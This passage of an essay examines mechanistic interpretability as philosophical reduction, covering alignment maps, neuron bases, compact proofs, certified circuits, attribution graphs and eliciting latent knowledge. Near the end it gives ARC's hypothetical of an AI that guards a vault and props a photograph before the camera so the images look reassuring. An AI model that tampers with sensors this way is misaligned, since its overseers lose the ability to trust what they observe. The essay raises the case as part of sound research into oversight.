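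As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

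Having more than one derivation need not count against reduction. Arithmetic follows from set theory under both von Neumann's definitions and Zermelo's, and neither derivation invalidates the other. Similarly, the XOR network can support two algorithms under two alignment maps, and both derivations may be valid, but neither algorithm is then *the* one the network uses. Lewis's argument for bridge principles required T1 to entail that only one thing fills a role, whereas in these networks many groups of neurons fill the same role.

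Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. For those who want a single explanation, they doubt that choosing the simplest will be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different algorithm because it uses one more neuron. Their networks were tiny, and they acknowledge that the problem might be milder in large language models. But they think this has to be shown, and the larger network gives some reason to doubt it.

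### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter's theorem but deny that it is a disaster. They imagine a circuit with one variable for whether the first pair matches and another, computed directly from all four inputs, for whether the two pairs are alike. No part of the circuit separately computes whether the second pair matches. A translation can still recover *B*₂, which is true exactly when the circuit's two variables agree. But changing *B*₁ while leaving *B*₂ alone means rewriting the rule for one of the circuit's variables. They think the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation gives full control over it, but the algorithm need not be a good explanation of what the circuit does.

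A good explanation, they argue, predicts what a system will do with new inputs. A child who really judges whether two faces match, and then compares that with a judgement about two shapes, should still manage when arrows replace the faces. Lookup tables do badly on this test. When Sutter's group fitted a map using some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. This reply seems right, and it brings back independent evidence, which was also the best defence against sham premises in A. Here, the evidence for a map is its success on cases that weren't used to build it.

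Most researchers also restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, to which the theorem does not apply. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps approached a perfect fit only late in training, roughly as the model learned the task. But the restriction needs a justification, and the usual one is the empirical claim that networks encode concepts linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language model encodes non-linearly, but researchers have found small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly.

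Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose we care about two numbers in a language model, *g* and *s*. The number *g* is 1 for sentences about a woman and −1 for sentences about a man, and it has no effect on the verb. A positive *s* makes the next verb plural, and *s* is −0.5 for every singular subject. We can describe the same state by *u* = *g* and *w* = *s* − *g*, which is a linear map that we can reverse with *s* = *w* + *u*. For a sentence about a man, *u* is −1 and *w* is 0.5. If we change *u* to 1, its value for a woman, and keep *w* fixed, *s* becomes 1.5 and the model produces a plural verb. The choice of *w* alone makes gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

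They found such a map in a real model, Pythia with a billion parameters. The model's ordinary outputs reveal the mistake, because it does not write "the woman are". The mistake is harder to detect in their other case, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to locate this variable, but slightly more flexible linear maps seemed to succeed. Giving "27 and 64" the carry value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when the team deleted the two dimensions the map had found, accuracy fell only to 98.8%. The model hardly needs them for addition, although it may have compensated for the loss.

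The weights entail that this intervention changes 91 to 81, but not that the model uses the same variable when nobody intervenes. People usually mean the second claim when they say that a model carries the one, so T2 should state it, and tests such as deletion bear on it directly. Lorenz and Tull propose a stricter form of causal abstraction that applies to each step of the algorithm separately, so matching the results of interventions is no longer enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) assumes a sound abstraction and examines which changes of description preserve it. This helps carry a good map over to a new description, but it doesn't help find a good map in the first place.

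### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying that interpretation, which lets them avoid choosing an alignment map. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

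To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own parent more than those of the other network. Resemblance here means that a linear function can turn one set of activations into the other. The score, which they call congruity, is 1 if a variant is equally likely to be closer to either network and 0 if it is always closer to its own parent.

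They tried the method on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote four sorting algorithms and two counting algorithms by hand, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between those with different sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. They also compared Pythia with GPT-2, an older family of language models from OpenAI, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

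This is good evidence that activations carry information about the algorithm that outputs do not, since all 600 handmade networks solved the task almost equally well. It also offers a way to study a small network in place of a large one. However, the method works only if someone has already identified the unimportant parts, and its measure of resemblance is linear, so the question of how networks encode information remains. The method also doesn't provide a T2 to derive and can only indicate whether two networks would share one.

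### Neurons as the vocabulary

Another way to limit D is to describe a network in terms of its own neurons. This leaves no translation to choose, so nobody can pick one to get the answer they want. For years most researchers thought this approach was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

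Several studies in 2026 challenged this view by examining the neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks, the layers of a language model that process each position in a text separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases, and estimated that about 90% of the cases in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He thinks that most apparent mixtures arise as a neuron's original job broadens. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

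Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job and how far one includes weak activations. The neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The label "*Titanic* neuron" is therefore an empirical generalization with exceptions, like "a gene is a stretch of DNA", and anyone who uses it in a derivation adds a premise to A.

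A neuron may also be better labelled by what it does than by what triggers it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that promotes the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Each fact is still spread over many neurons, but these generally represent concepts related to it.

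An explanation of a network's behaviour may be long even if each neuron is easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai objects in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that the paper's sparsity figures come from one model, and measured 23 models. The test counted the neurons a model must keep for each word or word fragment so that its prediction error rises by at most 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A derivation that mentions every neuron involved would therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron had a perfect label.

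Using neurons also does not make explanations unique. Méloux's group matched algorithms to neurons directly, without any rotation, and still found 159 matches in a network with six hidden neurons. Neurons are also only part of a language model, whose layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-type compression in this stream, where it is much more needed, but not in the neurons. The misleading maps for gender and for carrying both described the residual stream, so a vocabulary of neurons would not replace them.

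## What explanations of neural networks derive and what they assume

Describing a network in terms of neurons or features does not yield a single correct explanation. But published explanations still differ in how much follows from the weights and how much researchers had to add. The explanations that add least are all of small networks or small parts of larger ones.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

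Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head, a component that gives every position in the input a weight and copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. The figure is exact because a computer can run all 16.8 million possible inputs.

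Gross and colleagues wanted to prove high accuracy in fewer steps. Each of their proofs starts with a general argument that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of such a network, whatever its weights. A computer then completes the proof by doing the calculation for one network's weights. The result is a strong reduction under Definition 3.11. T2 is the claim that the network's accuracy is at least, say, 95%, D defines accuracy as the share of all possible inputs that the network gets right, and A is empty.

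To shorten the proofs, they first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it, so a number that is five larger than another gets about 480 times its weight. The head then copies the number with the most weight. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and all four inputs are that small in roughly 0.01% of cases.

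Since the head takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simple inputs must also be right on mixtures of them. Take the input 60, 12, 35, 20. The network is right on it if it is right on every input with the same largest number, the same last number and at most one other number from the original, such as 60, 12, 12, 20. Checking only these simple inputs is far quicker, and further shortcuts save more:

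| Method | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they handle parts of the network that depend on the same number. Suppose one part adds *y* to the score of the right answer and another subtracts *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always zero, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for a total of −10. A proof that uses the fact that both parts depend on *y* can rule that out.

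Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, and some guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Among proofs of the same type, guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the interpretation more closely.

The interpretation guided the search for these proofs but is not one of their premises, so a wrong interpretation would have weakened the guarantees without making them false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to measure the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods. This seems a good use for them. A proof that runs every input and a shorter one that checks only the simple inputs both entail that the network is accurate, but only the shorter one draws on how the network works, much as the geometric explanation of Putnam's peg draws on the shapes of the peg and the hole.

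### How errors add up

When a proof simplifies several parts of a network at once, it has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. If 100 errors of 0.01 are all positive, they add up to 1. If each is positive or negative at random, the total is usually around 0.1 in size. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case totals could be orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made some guarantees useless. They suggest settling for estimates of the typical case.

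Such an estimate would have to assume that the errors are roughly independent. Unless someone can derive that assumption from the weights, it belongs in A, and the reduction becomes weak. Boltzmann accepted the same weakening when he assumed that molecules about to collide are independent.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how the problem grows with depth. Gross and colleagues had written their proofs by hand, and this work outlines a way to build one automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one list of features. Let *εₗ* be the largest possible error of the description at layer *l*. Then

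*εₗ* ≤ *Kₗεₗ*₋₁ + *δₗ*

where *Kₗ* is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and *δₗ* is the new error at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is about 41, which is more than 4,000 times the error at any one layer. For current crosscoders, the resulting guarantees are informative about a single MLP layer but not about a whole model.

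A large part of *δₗ* comes from features that act on the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of a neuron's total input. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. Better descriptions can therefore tighten the bound, but not yet by enough.

### Certified circuits

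A proof can also be about one circuit instead of a whole network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark in a network the size of GPT-2. A solver, a program that either proves a statement or finds a counterexample, took about a minute to confirm that the circuit matches a simple rule on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

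The circuit comes from a language model that Somani modified by removing its normalization steps, replacing its usual attention formula with one that is easier to analyse, and swapping a trained attention head for a short program. The weights of the modified network entail the result, so the reduction is strong. Applying the result to the original network would require the premise that the original closes quotations in the same way. The proof also treats the calculations as exact, so even a claim about the modified network running on a real computer needs a premise about rounding.

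Small circuits may also be the exception. Choosing the right closing bracket is the same task with different symbols, but Somani had to keep all 144 attention heads to match it exactly.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares two kinds of circuits in image networks: certified circuits and circuits found by the usual method of testing a sample of inputs. The test was whether each circuit stays close to the full network for every image within a small distance of the originals. All the certified circuits did, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of the sampled ones did, depending on the task, although they were only slightly smaller. The assumption that results carry over from the sample to nearby images was therefore false for most of the sampled circuits. Replacing that assumption with a proof takes much longer. For one set of photographs, finding a circuit took a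 quarter of a second by sampling and about 50 minutes with certification.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to attention, extending findings about a single input to a bounded region around it. All this work includes limits that would otherwise be assumptions in the conclusions it derives, like the condition on *a* − *b* in the network that compares two integers, so the reductions are strong but the conclusions are narrow.

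### Attribution graphs

Current verification methods cannot handle the largest language models. For these, researchers at Anthropic draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps by which a model arrives at its next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which adds several things to the model's weights:

- **A substitute model.** A second network, the cross-layer transcoder, replaces the MLP neurons with features that are easier to label. For an 18-layer model, the best substitute produced the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or found very easy.
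- **Error terms.** For the prompt under study, the method adds back the difference between the substitute's activations and the original's, so that the outputs match exactly.
- **Fixed attention patterns.** The graph takes over the original model's attention weights for that prompt without explaining them. It treats the scaling factors in the normalization steps the same way.
- **Pruning and grouping.** A program removes about 90% of the nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand.

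Most of this does not belong in A. The attention patterns follow from the weights and the prompt, and so do the error terms once someone has specified the substitute, which serves as a very elaborate D. Every number in the graph can therefore be computed without any assumption about the world. Reading the graph as a description of how the original model works does require an assumption.

The exact match between the outputs is not evidence for that reading, because some error term will make up the difference however bad the substitute is. If the original model's value is 10 and the substitute's is 3, an error term of 7 corrects the value to 10. An error term is like the conditional "if T1 and D, then T2", which completes any derivation without explaining anything.

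Experiments on the original model provide better evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. Lindsey's team then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's output changed to "Sacramento". The graph implies this result, but the team had not used the result to draw the graph, so it is the kind of independent support that a premise in A needs.

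The support is weaker across many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the substitute and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, put certified bounds on the mismatch for simpler substitutes that cover one layer each. In GPT-2 the substitutes for later layers were less faithful, and examples with large errors confirmed that the bounds were not merely too cautious. Retraining one substitute to lower its bound reduced the bound by about 90%. They also found that rewording a sentence can change which features are active, although the model itself sometimes changes its answer too. Their bounds still rest on an assumption, because they estimate the range of activations at each layer from examples instead of deriving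 it from the range of inputs.

Fixing the attention patterns can leave out the most interesting part of the computation. Asked a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the model chose "(B) 1945". The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that depended on attention. Ameisen and colleagues point out that one can draw the same kind of graph with a model's own neurons, which would remove the need for a substitute but leave the attention patterns unexplained.

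Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The figure of a quarter reflects their judgement of what they understood, not a measured rate of correct explanations. Other groups can now check such cases, because Anthropic has released a version of the method for openly available models, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models.

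### Self-repair

The graph for Dallas also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't pass through Texas. The model uses both routes at once, so the answer has two partial causes within one network.

Sometimes a second route becomes important only when the first one fails. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name. When they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over much of the copying. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in whole layers. When they removed one attention layer from a DeepMind language model, a later layer partly made up for it, even though nobody had trained the model with parts missing. They called this the Hydra effect.

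Rescaling explains some of this apparent multiple realization inside a single network. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs in many models, is usually incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Part of it comes from the final normalization step, which roughly divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 towards the right answer, and everything else contributes 8 in an unrelated direction. The total size is √(6² + 8²) = 10, so the answer scores 0.6. Removing one head reduces the size to about 8.5 and the score to about 0.35. If the divisor had stayed at 10, the score would have fallen to 0.30. Rescaling therefore recovers a sixth of the loss, though no other component has taken over the missing head's function.

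In a stronger case, Somani took a tiny transformer with about 8,000 parameters, replaced its attention heads with short programs, and retrained it. The network performed well again, but it had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani changed the training to make each replaced head matter, a later head did the job instead. Here training did produce a new realizer. Realizers can also change during ordinary training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that the size of a circuit can fluctuate considerably while the algorithm stays the same.

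Self-repair does not prevent a strong reduction, since the weights also entail what a damaged network will do. But it does invalidate the common inference that a component does not matter if the network works without it. It also makes explanations longer, since "this head copies the name" has to be replaced by a list of the heads that copy the name and the conditions under which each one does so.

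### The objection from complexity

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that networks are the wrong kind of system to explain by their parts. They point out that meteorologists do not track every molecule of air and psychologists do not add up the contribution of every neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so it seems unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph. If someone could, the model itself could have been far smaller. A summary that leaves out rare cases is also of little use for safety, because those are often the dangerous ones.

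This is an argument against short derivations. It gives no reason to doubt that the weights entail the behaviour, because premises can entail a conclusion even if they fill a terabyte. And it applies mainly to explaining everything a model does. A paragraph could still explain how a model does one thing, just as the gas law is short although a complete description of a gas would be enormous. The weather example can also be used against the argument, because meteorologists use equations for fluids, and Deng and colleagues derived equations of this kind from the motion of molecules, though only for thin gases and under strong assumptions.

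The point about rare cases is harder to answer. In the proofs about the largest number, the quickest methods failed to cover a large share of the inputs, even though the networks were tiny. A guarantee of 95% also does not identify the inputs in the other 5%.

Hendrycks and Hiscott add that such research has a poor record. In one example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of a large model that answer multiple-choice questions, and those parts did worse when the format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, which they compare to studying the weather instead of the molecules. This changes the vocabulary in D but does not avoid reduction. If a certain pattern stands for honesty, one can still ask whether the weights entail that changing the pattern makes the model more honest.

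In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) makes a stronger-sounding claim, that a network's large-scale behaviour "cannot be analytically derived" from the activity of its neurons. Yet Havlík grants that a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input. (When a chatbot's answers vary, it is usually because a program picks each word at random according to the network's probabilities.) If "analytically" means by a formula instead of by running the network, the claim is that abilities are weakly emergent, like the outcome of a pattern in the Game of Life, and this is compatible with strong reduction.

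As part of his evidence, Havlík cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could derive a network's abilities from its training method and data alone, but it does not count against deriving them from the finished weights, which already contain the results of training. Havlík also emphasises that recognising a cat is an ability of the whole network and not of any neuron. Like Mayr's claim about organisms, this holds only when the parts are considered without their arrangement, and T1 includes how the neurons are connected.

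A third version concerns what a system will do in the world. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that a capable AI system is probably computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of predicting its behaviour in detail is quicker than running it in its actual environment. Part of this argument does count against strong reduction. The weights don't entail what the environment will be like, so deriving what the system does there requires a description of the environment in A, and the reduction is at best weak. The rest of the argument is again about the length of the derivation. One reader replied that nobody can predict the individual moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The essay also allows that simplified models can make reliable predictions of limited scope.

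Researchers who trace circuits often accept that models are complex. In their contribution to the Neuronpedia collection, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of models to biology, since nobody designed the mechanisms in either. Muscles and nerves are complex and have mechanisms worth finding, so the comparison is a fair reply to the claim that complex systems have none. It also lowers expectations for explanations of models, since explanations in biology tend to be partial and to have exceptions.

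### A model's concepts and ours

So far T2 has been a claim about what a network does or how it does it, but people also want to know what a network's internal states represent. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action, and the system chooses actions that lead to reassuring pictures. One such action might be to put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens. The model may internally represent the difference between the diamond and the photograph, but the predicted pictures don't show it. ARC calls the problem of getting such information out of a model "eliciting latent knowledge".

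With unlimited computing power, one might try to solve this by reduction. T1 would be the theory of the world implicit in the model, and T2 would be ordinary human physics, which includes diamonds. One would search for a proof that T1 entails T2 under normal conditions, as physicists recover Newton's mechanics from relativity. The bridge principles in that proof would specify which of the model's internal states stand for the diamond, so one could read those states even when the cameras were misleading.

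Under normal conditions, the diamond is in the vault whenever the cameras show it there. If T2 contains little more than this, it can be derived whether "diamond" is matched to the model's state for the diamond or to its state for the picture. Both states then fill the same role, which Lewis's argument excludes. The two bridge principles disagree only when someone has interfered with the cameras, which is the case that matters. A richer T2 helps, as it did for temperature. It could include, for instance, the fact that covering the lens removes the picture but not the diamond. However, T2 can include only situations that people understand, and the worry is about interference that nobody has thought of.

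The model might also have no single theory to reduce. It could mix detailed and coarse descriptions of the same objects, or use rules of thumb that work without implying any physical law. A rule such as "vaults that nobody opens keep their contents" predicts the pictures well but does not entail human physics.

Some researchers expect the translation to be easier than this because they think capable systems will arrive at much the same concepts as people. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. John Wentworth argues for a similar idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a few quantities, such as the energy of a gas, carry nearly all the information useful for prediction, whoever is predicting.

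One objection is that these hypotheses assume a clean reduction of the kind Nagel described, which physics seldom provides. Even the laws of heat follow from mechanics only with statistical assumptions and a choice about which arrangements of molecules to treat as the same. A different observer might choose differently. Another objection is that current networks learn mostly from human texts and photographs, so their agreement may reflect their data and not the structure of the world.

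This objection is a reason not to expect a strong reduction between a model's concepts and ours, but it does not rule out a weak one. For a concept such as "diamond", it may not matter why the model shares it, as long as it does. But a weak reduction would be less reassuring here than in physics, where we can test whether a gas satisfies the assumptions about its molecules. The assumption that the model groups situations as people do is hardest to test in unfamiliar situations, which is where the translation is needed.

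ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes avoiding translation by looking for the reason behind a correlation in a model's output. Suppose two distant sensors on the grid of the Game of Life often detect live cells one after the other. The reason is that gliders travel between them, and finding that reason locates gliders in a model whose rules are stated only in terms of cells. In the vault, several cameras normally agree because there is a diamond in front of them. If they ever agree for a different reason, that is a warning, even if nobody can work out what has happened.

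The proposal relies on explanation more than entailment. In both situations the model's weights entail the same reassuring pictures, and only the reasons differ. ARC therefore needs a formal account of what counts as a reason, explanations specific enough to separate the two situations, and a test of whether a case falls under an explanation. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC is fairly hopeful about the formal account and the test. It offers no simple argument that the explanations can be found efficiently, and identifies this as the plan's main technical risk.
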